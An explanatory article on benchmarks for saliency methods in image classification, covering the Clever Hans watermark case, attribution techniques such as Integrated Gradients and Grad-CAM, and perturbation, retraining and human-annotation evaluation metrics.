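# Benchmark datasets for saliency methods, and whether they lead to more robust and safer image classifiers

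## Saliency maps and the argument for benchmarking them

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of scores that estimates how much each pixel or region of a picture counted in a neural network's output. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the photograph: a network labels a picture "horse", and a bright patch covers the pixels that supposedly produced the label. The algorithm that computes the map is a saliency method, though many authors write "feature attribution method" for the same thing. (Vision scientists also use "saliency map" for a map of where people's eyes go first. That is a separate subject with its own datasets.)

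Dozens of saliency methods exist, and two of them often give different maps for the same network and image. Researchers have therefore built benchmark datasets of images for which they claim to know what a correct map would show, so that they can score methods against it. Their motive is largely practical, since a developer who can see what a classifier relies on might catch one that gets right answers for a bad reason and fix it before anyone depends on it.

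### The horse and the watermark

This hope comes from cases like the much-cited one in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to compute saliency maps for a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs labelled with twenty kinds of object. On some horse pictures, the map was brightest over a copyright tag in the lower left corner, away from the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use.

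The team then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse".

This classifier was a Fisher vector model rather than a neural network. This older design summarises many small patches of the image in one long vector and applies a linear classifier to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a neural network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection and then adapted to PASCAL VOC. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag left its output virtually unchanged. Yet the two systems had almost the same average precision on horses (a score for ranking pictures that contain the object above pictures that do not), with 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network. Across all twenty classes, the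 Fisher vector model trailed by twelve points, so someone reading only the scores would have counted horses among its strengths.

The neural network also relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. It accepted only square images, so the team had padded the pictures at the edges, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The network learned to treat that padding as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers missed this when they inspected maps for all twenty classes by eye. They found it only with their program, spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks the maps to a common size, groups similar maps into clusters and picks out classes whose clusters are well separated.

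They named this kind of behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching his questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats the term as equivalent to shortcut learning. They concluded that standard test scores cannot distinguish a sound strategy from a Clever Hans strategy, but that people can do so using saliency maps. They expected the horse classifier to fail on pictures from outside the benchmark.

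A later experiment, reported in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), supports the claim about test scores. Networks learned to separate horses from zebras while the experimenters varied how often a watermark appeared. At a watermarking rate of 25%, the watermark already ranked near the top of twelve image segments in the saliency maps, but accuracy changed by only 3.6%, compared with 50% for a network that had learned only the watermark.

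The map showed Lapuschkin and colleagues where to look, but the cutting and pasting established that the classifier depended on the tag. A bright corner on its own would have been weaker evidence than it seems, because Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that maps also highlight watermarks that carried no information about the label.

### How saliency methods work

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives the usual description of a convolutional image classifier. The image passes through a stack of layers as a grid of colour values. Each layer slides a set of learned filters over the previous layer's output, sets negative responses to zero and often keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The last layers combine the results into a score $S_c$ for every class $c$, and a final step turns the scores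 into probabilities. Training adjusts the filters until the true class of each training image gets a high probability, but it does not favour filters that respond to a horse over filters that respond to a tag that often appears with horses.

The plainest saliency method uses the gradient. If $S_c$ were a linear function of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, the weight on each pixel would directly measure its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated it by a linear function close to the image at hand, $I_0$, and used the weights of the approximation:

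$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{k}\,|w_{ijk}|$$

$M_{ij}$ is the value of the map at row $i$ and column $j$, and the maximum is over the colour channels $k$. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score greatly.

However, an input can contribute to a network's output even when small changes to that input have no effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method attributes none of the output to the input, even though only the input could have raised the output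 from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline image $x'$, often an all-black one, to the actual image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output and $i$ indexes the pixels. In the toy example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property the paper calls completeness. The method requires between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network per image, and its attributions depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel gets zero attribution even if the network's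 output depends on it.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops short of the pixels. It works on the last convolutional layer, where the responses still have a position in the image but correspond to larger things, such as parts of objects. Each filter $k$ in that layer produces a small grid of responses $A^k$. The method averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of the grid to get a weight for that filter, then adds up the grids by weight:

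$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU discards evidence against the class. For VGG-16, a standard network of the period, the resulting map is a 14 by 14 grid, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM maps are therefore smooth blobs, while gradient maps are speckled and finely detailed.

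Other methods alter the image and record how the output changes. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in the same 2013 paper, slides a grey square over the image and measures how far the probability of the correct class falls at each position. RISE covers the image with many random masks and rates each pixel by the scores the network gave while that pixel was visible. LIME divides the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), hides random selections of them and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP assigns each feature, usually a superpixel, the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. LRP, the method in the horse case, keeps the image intact and passes the class score backwards layer by layer. It divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, in proportion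 to their contributions, so that the total stays constant down to the pixels.

### Why the methods are hard to check

These methods can disagree even when none of them contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. The method underlying SHAP switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time and averages over the possible orders. It gives each input half, because whichever is switched second raises the minimum. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

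The disagreement is large on real networks. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what replaces a missing pixel or which baseline the method starts from, and argue that every method involves such choices.

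The choice of method can also determine what an observer notices. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed networks as they learned to play the video game Breakout, in which a strong strategy is to dig a tunnel through the side of a wall of bricks. In the LRP maps, the tunnel became more important as training went on, while gradient maps of the same networks gave it no weight at any stage. The team reasonably counted this in LRP's favour, since the networks did build tunnels. But this favours a method because its maps fit what the observer already believes, and researchers hope to use maps when they do not yet know what the network relies on.

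Sundararajan and colleagues had run into the same difficulty. When a map looks wrong, the method may be at fault, or the network may rely on something odd. If the test involves altering the image, the altered image may be so unlike the training data that the network's response means little. They reported that no empirical test they could think of could separate these possibilities, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that a method should provably have. Benchmark builders instead looked for cases where they could know the right answer beforehand.

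### Two things called ground truth

A benchmark scores a saliency map against a correct answer, called the ground truth, which can mean two things. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features responsible for the label in the world from the features that influenced a particular network's output, whether or not the network was right to use them. A map is faithful if it matches the features the network used.

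The Fisher vector model recognises horse photographs by the watermark rather than the animal, so an accurate saliency map for this model is bright on the watermark. A map that is bright on the horse would misrepresent the model. It would still look sensible and earn a high localisation score (a measure of how much of a map falls inside a marked region) against an outline of the horse, so the model's fault would stay hidden.

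For the neural network that ignored the tag, the photograph, label and outline are the same, but the map on the animal now both matches the outline and is faithful to the network, while the map on the tag does neither. An outline drawn on a photograph therefore cannot establish faithfulness without knowledge of the network, no matter who draws it or how carefully.

A researcher can use the same measurement to evaluate either a classifier or a saliency method, depending on which one they already trust. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average relevance outside an object's bounding box by the average relevance inside it. They trusted LRP, so they took a high ratio to mean that the classifier relies on background. Someone who trusted the classifier to use the object would instead conclude that LRP's maps are poor, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which conclusion is right.

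Neither notion is clear-cut. Within PASCAL VOC the tag does predict horses, and Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that the inference is valid in the world the dataset portrays. It becomes a fault only when the classifier has to work elsewhere. A feature can also be useful to the network without carrying information about the label, as with suppressors, which help a model cancel noise in another feature. Still, debugging depends on the distinction, because a shortcut is a gap between what the network used and what it should have used. Finding one requires both a faithful map and someone who knows what the label should depend on.

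### From a benchmark to a safer network

Written out in full, the case for benchmarks as a contribution to safety is a chain of five links:

1. A dataset ranks saliency methods correctly.
2. The methods that rank higher reveal real faults in real classifiers.
3. People, or programs that process the maps, recognise those faults as faults.
4. Developers can correct the faults once they know of them.
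5. The corrected network is safer in use.

Each step in the argument needs its own evidence, because any one can fail while the others hold. A ranking may be correct for the benchmark's images and networks but not for images from a hospital's scanner. A map may show the fault but its readers may miss it, as the researchers did with the aeroplane padding. Developers may know exactly what is wrong but have no images without the shortcut to retrain on. A network that stops using one shortcut may start using another, so that its maps improve but it makes no fewer errors in use.

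The horse case concerns revealing and recognising faults, but not correcting them. Selvaraju and colleagues also corrected one in a small demonstration. They took the top 250 images for "doctor" and for "nurse" from an image search engine and adapted a VGG-16 network to tell them apart. The network did well on held-out images from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors and male nurses, because 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same and retrained. The new network reached 90% accuracy on what they describe as a more balanced test set.

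This example is encouraging because it goes from map to correction about as completely as a single example can, but it is limited as evidence. No comparison group tried to find the problem without maps, and counting the errors or the training images by gender would also have exposed it. The description also leaves some doubt about whether the 82% and the 90% come from the same test images. No benchmark played a part in either this case or the horse case. Selvaraju and colleagues used a method they had invented, and the horse team used LRP, which several of them had helped develop. The value of benchmarking depends on whether a method that ranks higher on some dataset would have found more faults, or found them sooner, and neither case tests this.

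### Two senses of "robust"

Claims about the last link often use the word "robust", which has two meanings in this field. One is robustness to distribution shift, a difference between the images a network trained on and those it is later given. Clark and colleagues measured the effect of such a shift by training networks to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a watermark. They scored the networks by the probability of rating a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. The networks scored 0.92 on new photographs with the same pattern, 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, and 0.86 when there was no watermark. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

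The other meaning concerns adversarial perturbations, which are computed changes to an image, too slight for a person to see, that make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave the label "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. This attack involved no watermark, and balancing the training data, as in the doctor and nurse example, does not defend against it. The five links concern shortcuts, and so mostly distribution shift. A study that shows improved robustness to distribution shift does not by itself show resistance to an attacker.

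Authors sometimes call saliency maps robust as well. On the altered photograph, Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still fell on the right animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues describe as robustness to adversarial noise. This robustness is a property of their method, but the network still misclassified the photograph with near-total confidence.

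## Scoring maps on photographs when the right answer is unknown

Researchers can't look up which pixels a network used to classify an ordinary photograph, so they erase pixels and measure how the class score changes. If a saliency map is faithful, erasing the pixels it rates highly should lower the score more than erasing other pixels. The occlusion method erases pixels to produce maps, and several popular tests do so to grade maps from any method.

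### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two tests that do not rely on human judgement, because a network may recognise a car partly from the road around it.

For deletion, a program sorts the pixels by their value in the map, replaces the top batch with a constant, records the probability of the class, and repeats until no original pixels remain. It then plots probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A good map makes the probability drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

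As a made-up example, take a photograph divided into four patches (a copyright tag, a horse, grass and sky) and a network that relies mostly on the tag. Map A ranks the patches tag, horse, grass, sky. Map B ranks them horse, grass, sky, tag. Deletion might give these probabilities for "horse":

| Patches removed | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
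| 3 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The area is the average of the first and last values plus the sum of the three in between, all divided by four. Map A gets (0.475 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 4 ≈ 0.26 and map B gets (0.475 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.70) / 4 ≈ 0.68. Deletion therefore ranks map A as better, which is correct for this network.

The two tests can give different results when the image contains the same cue twice. Suppose there are two tags, and the probability is 0.9 if either is visible and 0.1 otherwise. One map ranks both tags first, and another ranks one tag first and the other last. Insertion gives both maps 0.80, because the first restored tag is enough. Deletion gives the first map 0.40 and the second 0.80. A developer who wants to remove a shortcut from the training data needs to know about both tags, so deletion is the more useful test in this case.

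On ImageNet photographs and the standard network ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion score of 0.108 for their own method, RISE, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. The insertion scores were 0.727, 0.694 and 0.677, respectively. RISE had an advantage, though, because the scores it uses from masked images are close to what insertion measures.

### Images unlike any the network has seen

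Removing pixels also adds edges and shapes that were not in the photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that an oval region restored onto a plain background might make a classifier answer "balloon". For insertion, they started from a blurred image to soften these edges. For deletion, they kept the constant fill, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

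Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the fill itself lowers accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there. The first network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images. A steep deletion curve therefore does not by itself show that the erased pixels mattered.

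Their answer was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-rated 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour, and make further copies of the dataset at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train five new networks from random starting weights on each copy.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. A method does well if accuracy falls further.

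The first trial of the test used artificial data with sixteen features, only four of which carried information about the label. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the four useful ones last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the four useful ones remained.

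On photographs from ImageNet and two smaller collections, of food and of birds, some of the best-known methods did no better than random removal, and often did worse. These were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network). They also failed to beat a Sobel filter, which only marks edges and doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random removal.

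### What retraining leaves out

ROAR scores one network's maps by the accuracy of other networks, which matters a great deal when the maps are used to find shortcuts. If a map correctly marks the copyright tag in the horse photographs, ROAR erases the tag and trains a new network, which can learn to recognise the horse itself. Accuracy barely falls, so the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that redundant cues can hide a feature's importance. They suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy of the information has been removed. That may work for two copies of a watermark, but in the horse photographs the horse also identifies the class, so accuracy would drop only after most of the picture had been erased.

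ROAR also takes a lot of computation (the study generated 540 modified datasets). It scores a method as a whole, so a doctor or an engineer can't use it to judge whether a particular map is any good.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shape of the erased region can reveal the class, which is a subtler fault in ROAR. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good map marks the object. Erasing the object leaves a grey patch on the same side, so the retrained network can still classify the image from the patch's position. Accuracy stays high, and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

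They wrote this down with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of erased pixels and $x'$ the image after filling:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask. The third term would offset the second, but it is zero when the fill colour is fixed, because anyone who sees the image can then recover the mask. The score therefore includes all the class information in the mask's shape.

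The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, a network trained on the masks alone, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy when the masks came from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients. A network trained on full images reached 85%.

### Attempts at repair

Their replacement, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the erased region harder to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has weight 1/6, and each diagonal one has weight 1/12. When some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together.

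Rong and colleagues then ranked eight methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. With a fixed fill and retraining, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining, which cut computation by about 99%.

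The ranking of SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients depended heavily on the fill. With the fixed colour, it was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. With the neighbour fill, it was the best in both. Hooker and colleagues had found that the same method did worse than random, though on other datasets. Some of ROAR's discouraging results may therefore be due more to the grey patches than to the saliency methods.

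*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD both give better scores to blurry maps. Blurring a finished map can't add any information about the network, so it shouldn't improve the map's score on a test of faithfulness.

F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the network instead of the fill for erased pixels. It fine-tunes the network once on images with randomly erased parts, without using any saliency map, so the shape of a map can't affect the training. At test time, it erases only a random portion of the pixels that a map marks, which keeps the images close to those used for fine-tuning. F-Fidelity takes less compute than ROAR and is fairer, but it still tests an altered version of the network that the maps explain.

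Even with a sensible fill, the tester has choices to make. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the size of the erased patches, what replaces them, and whether to follow the probability of the predicted class or the true class. The last choice matters only when the network misclassifies an image, but those are the images a developer most wants explained.

### Randomising the network

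Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In their parameter test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compared the map with the original at each stage. In their label test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

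Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, failed because their maps hardly changed when the network's upper layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input fell in between. Both multiply by the pixel values, so the object's outline can survive in the map regardless of what the network computes. The sharp, convincing detail in some maps comes from the photograph, much as it would with an edge detector.

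This result was important because Guided Backpropagation produces some of the most attractive maps. But the checks have drawn serious objections. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of tasks confounds the comparison. If each image contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will outline that object, so two maps can look alike because of the image. On simple tasks they designed, some of the original conclusions no longer held.

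Binder and colleagues raised two further problems in 2023. Uninformative maps with no correlation between pixels score very well on the parameter test, because they never resemble one another. Randomising the network from the top also leaves the lower layers intact, so the channels with the strongest responses tend to stay influential, and even a faithful map should change only to a limited extent. They concluded that the test should not be used to rank methods. It works better as a minimum requirement, because a map that stays the same after the network has changed completely is no use for debugging, but one that changes may still be wrong.

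### Are the scores reliable?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the metrics themselves. They borrowed from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, where researchers also cannot directly observe what they want to measure. A measure must be reliable to be valid, so they checked the metrics' reliability. They treated each image as a rater, and a good metric should lead different raters to rank the saliency methods in the same order.

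Krippendorff's alpha expresses this agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The team tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on one CIFAR-10 network, using two kinds of metric. The first closely resembles deletion and averages the drop in probability over the first pixels removed. The second replaces one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's value in the map with the resulting drop. The highest alpha in any version was 0.48. The edge detector's rank was much the same on most images, and without it the highest alpha was 0.37.

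The metrics also ranked the methods differently. Gradient times input and SHAP scored best when the most important pixels were replaced first, while the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) scored best when the least important were replaced first. An edge detector doesn't use the network at all, so a metric on which it can score best isn't measuring faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues' explanation is that edge detectors give low values to large areas of flat colour, and painting those areas with the mean colour removes little that the network needs. Even scores from the same metric had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77 when the replaced pixels were filled in two different ways.

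All of these results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues say they show what can go wrong rather than what happens in general. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, a 2023 follow-up, uses the same alpha and reports attempts to raise it by changing how the network is trained.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the reliability tests to metrics that erase nothing. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two of them from a target class, and assumed that evidence for the class should lie in those two. Their precision score is the share of a map's positive values that does so. With eight saliency methods, the alphas for precision were:

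| Mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

For the larger network and easy classes, these figures are much better than Tomsett's, although the networks, methods and images all differ. For VGG-11, they stay below the usual threshold throughout.

A high alpha can also mislead. For the mountain dogs, where the maps separated the breeds poorly, a second score called sensitivity reached an alpha of 0.98 on ResNet-50. Sensitivity is the positive share of a map's total weight on the target photographs. One of the four methods compared, B-cos, produces hardly any negative values, so it will score well on sensitivity almost regardless of the image. The consistent ranking probably reflects differences in how often the methods produce negative values. Fresz and colleagues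 note that a map with a single bright pixel in the right photograph would get perfect scores, and that different metrics usually rank the methods differently.

### Whether the metrics should agree

Quantus, an open-source toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, collects dozens of metrics, including ROAD. This makes it easy to run several tests on one method, but also to report only those on which the method does well. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and publishing the disagreements between them.

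Recent work is divided on how fundamentally the metrics disagree. *DeepFaith* (2025) offers a proof that ten metrics, including deletion and insertion, share the same best map. The proof assumes that a suitable map exists and that the effect of a perturbation is measured in one fixed way. It also applies only to the best map. Real methods produce imperfect maps, which metrics can rank in opposite orders even when they agree on the best one.

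Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals do occur between three established criteria. Two of them, originally for text, resemble insertion and deletion. If $s(x)$ is the network's score for the input $x$ and $R$ is the set of features that an explanation selects, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

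where $x^{R}$ keeps only the selected features and $x^{\setminus R}$ removes them. Low sufficiency scores and high comprehensiveness scores count as faithful. In the example with two tags, an explanation that selects one tag has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is ideal, and a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is poor. The third criterion, infidelity, checks whether the values in a map predict the size of the change in the score under many perturbations.

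Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what it claims about the network, and that each criterion specifies this differently. On this view, better engineering won't make all the metrics agree, and whoever picks one has to justify it by its intended use. That seems right for the tags. Someone who only wants to know whether the network can classify an image from a watermark alone can use sufficiency, but someone who plans to clean the dataset needs comprehensiveness.

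It doesn't justify all of the disagreement, though. Changing the fill colour shouldn't change which method scores best, and a metric that ranks an edge detector above saliency methods isn't useful for any purpose.

### What the tests can establish

These tests are most useful for ruling methods out. If a method's maps stay the same after the network's weights are randomized, or score no better than random maps under several reasonable ways of filling in the erased pixels, a developer has good reason to drop it. Deletion also gives direct evidence about a single image when the erased region is small and the replacement looks natural, as with the copyright tag on the horse picture.

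The tests are much worse at identifying the best of the methods that remain. The ranking can depend on the fill used for removed pixels, the order of removal and the network, and without a known answer, nobody can tell which of two conflicting rankings is correct. The argument that benchmarks lead to safer networks first requires a correct ranking.

Tomsett and colleagues wrote that a true test of a metric's validity would require ground-truth maps. In early experiments, they tried to make some by generating images from rules like those used in tests of human visual reasoning. They could get such maps only for very simple models, and the results did not match what they found with larger networks and real photographs.

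## Datasets in which people mark the right answer

A simpler way to get ground-truth maps for real photographs is to have people mark the part of each picture that they think justifies its label. A program then measures how well a saliency map matches the marked area. Public datasets such as PASCAL VOC already include outlines of the labelled objects, so researchers can often run this test without hiring annotators.

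### From a marking to a score

An annotator may draw a box around the object or trace its outline to make a mask. When several people mark the same picture, researchers can also add up the markings into an attention map, in which a pixel's value rises with the number of people who marked it. Researchers then compare the saliency map $E$ with the marked region $A$, usually with one of three measures.

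The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel of the saliency map. That pixel counts as a hit if it lies inside the marked region, and the score is the share of images with a hit. Papers on medical images often call this score the hit rate.

The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. For one image, it is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the region:

$$\text{EBPG} = \frac{\sum_{p \in A} E(p)}{\sum_{p} E(p)}$$

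Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a region $B$ by keeping only the pixels above some threshold. It then divides the area that the two regions share by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap A|}{|B \cup A|}$$

Because the result depends on the threshold, *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) computes IoU at every threshold and reports both the best value and the average.

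These measures can rank the same maps differently. Suppose a picture consists of 100 squares and a horse fills 20 of them. Map A marks only the five squares of the horse's head. Map B spreads almost evenly over the 50 squares in the lower half of the picture, which contain the whole horse, and its brightest point is on the horse's back. Both maps score a hit in the pointing game. Map A has the higher energy score (1, against about 0.4 for map B), but map B has the higher IoU (20/50 = 0.40, against 5/20 = 0.25 for map A). If the network recognises horses by the head alone, map A is exactly right, yet IoU ranks it below map B.

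Scores also depend on the size of the object. The chance that a random point falls inside the marked region equals the region's share of the image, so a pointing game score of 0.6 is far above chance for a small bird but no better than chance for a horse that fills 60% of the image.

### Ten annotators per picture

Outlining an object marks every part of it as equally important. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, 2021) wanted a finer ground truth, so they recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to draw around the areas that best explained what the object was. Ten people marked each picture. The collection has 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet, with twenty classes in each, and some text documents. The annotators tended to mark the faces of living things.

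The team then removed all marks outside the object's exact outline to correct slips of the mouse. This also removed any background that annotators had marked on purpose. For example, if an annotator marked the rails because they helped to identify a train, the final map would not include them.

Mohseni and colleagues scored a saliency map by its average per-pixel difference from the attention map, with both scaled from 0 to 1. They tried this on Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Scores against the attention maps correlated at 0.90 with scores against plain outlines, so the extra annotation changed the scores fairly little for these photographs.

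They also had 200 people rate how well each map explained the animal in the picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the attention-map scores and 0.27 with the outline scores. The attention-map scores predicted the ratings better, but neither set of scores predicted them well.

Participants were stricter about maps that missed part of the animal than about maps that spilled onto the background. This bias matters for finding shortcuts, because a bright patch of background is the usual sign of one. No map got a rating below 3, even though several scored under 0.3 against both kinds of mask. Participants also rated LIME's blocky maps differently from Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the scores did not account for this difference. Mohseni and colleagues stated that their benchmark checks whether a map makes sense to people and assumes the map is already faithful to the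 network.

### Saliency-Bench

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, revised March 2025) collects eight datasets in a common format and compares six saliency methods on classifiers trained on each dataset. The last column of the table gives the highest IoU that any of the six methods reached on a ResNet-18.

| Task | Images | Source of the markings | Best IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 5,000 (3,454 marked) | Five annotators | 0.34, Integrated Gradients |
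| Natural or urban scene | 5,000 (3,052 marked) | Five annotators | 0.54, RISE |
| Lung nodule or none | 5,250 | Up to four radiologists per scan | 0.15, Occlusion |
| Pancreatic tumour or none | 361 | Medical student, then radiologist | 0.12, RISE |
| Prohibited item in luggage X-ray | 17,654 | Security inspectors (boxes) | 0.17, Occlusion |
| Breed of cat or dog | 7,390 | Outline of the animal | 0.19, RISE |
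| Human action | 11,511 | Extracted foreground | 0.44, RISE |
| Everyday object | 4,318 | Outline of the object | 0.54, RISE |

Nobody marked what justifies the label in the last three datasets, so Zhang and colleagues used the foreground instead, assuming that a person would point to it. This assumption is reasonable for telling a cat from a dog, but less so for telling one breed from another, which may depend on the ears or the coat.

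The choice of dataset affected the scores more than the choice of method. On six of the eight datasets, all six methods scored within about 0.06 of each other, while the best score ranged from 0.12 on tumours to 0.54 on scenes and objects. Small targets probably explain part of this range, since a slightly misplaced highlighted area can miss a small tumour altogether.

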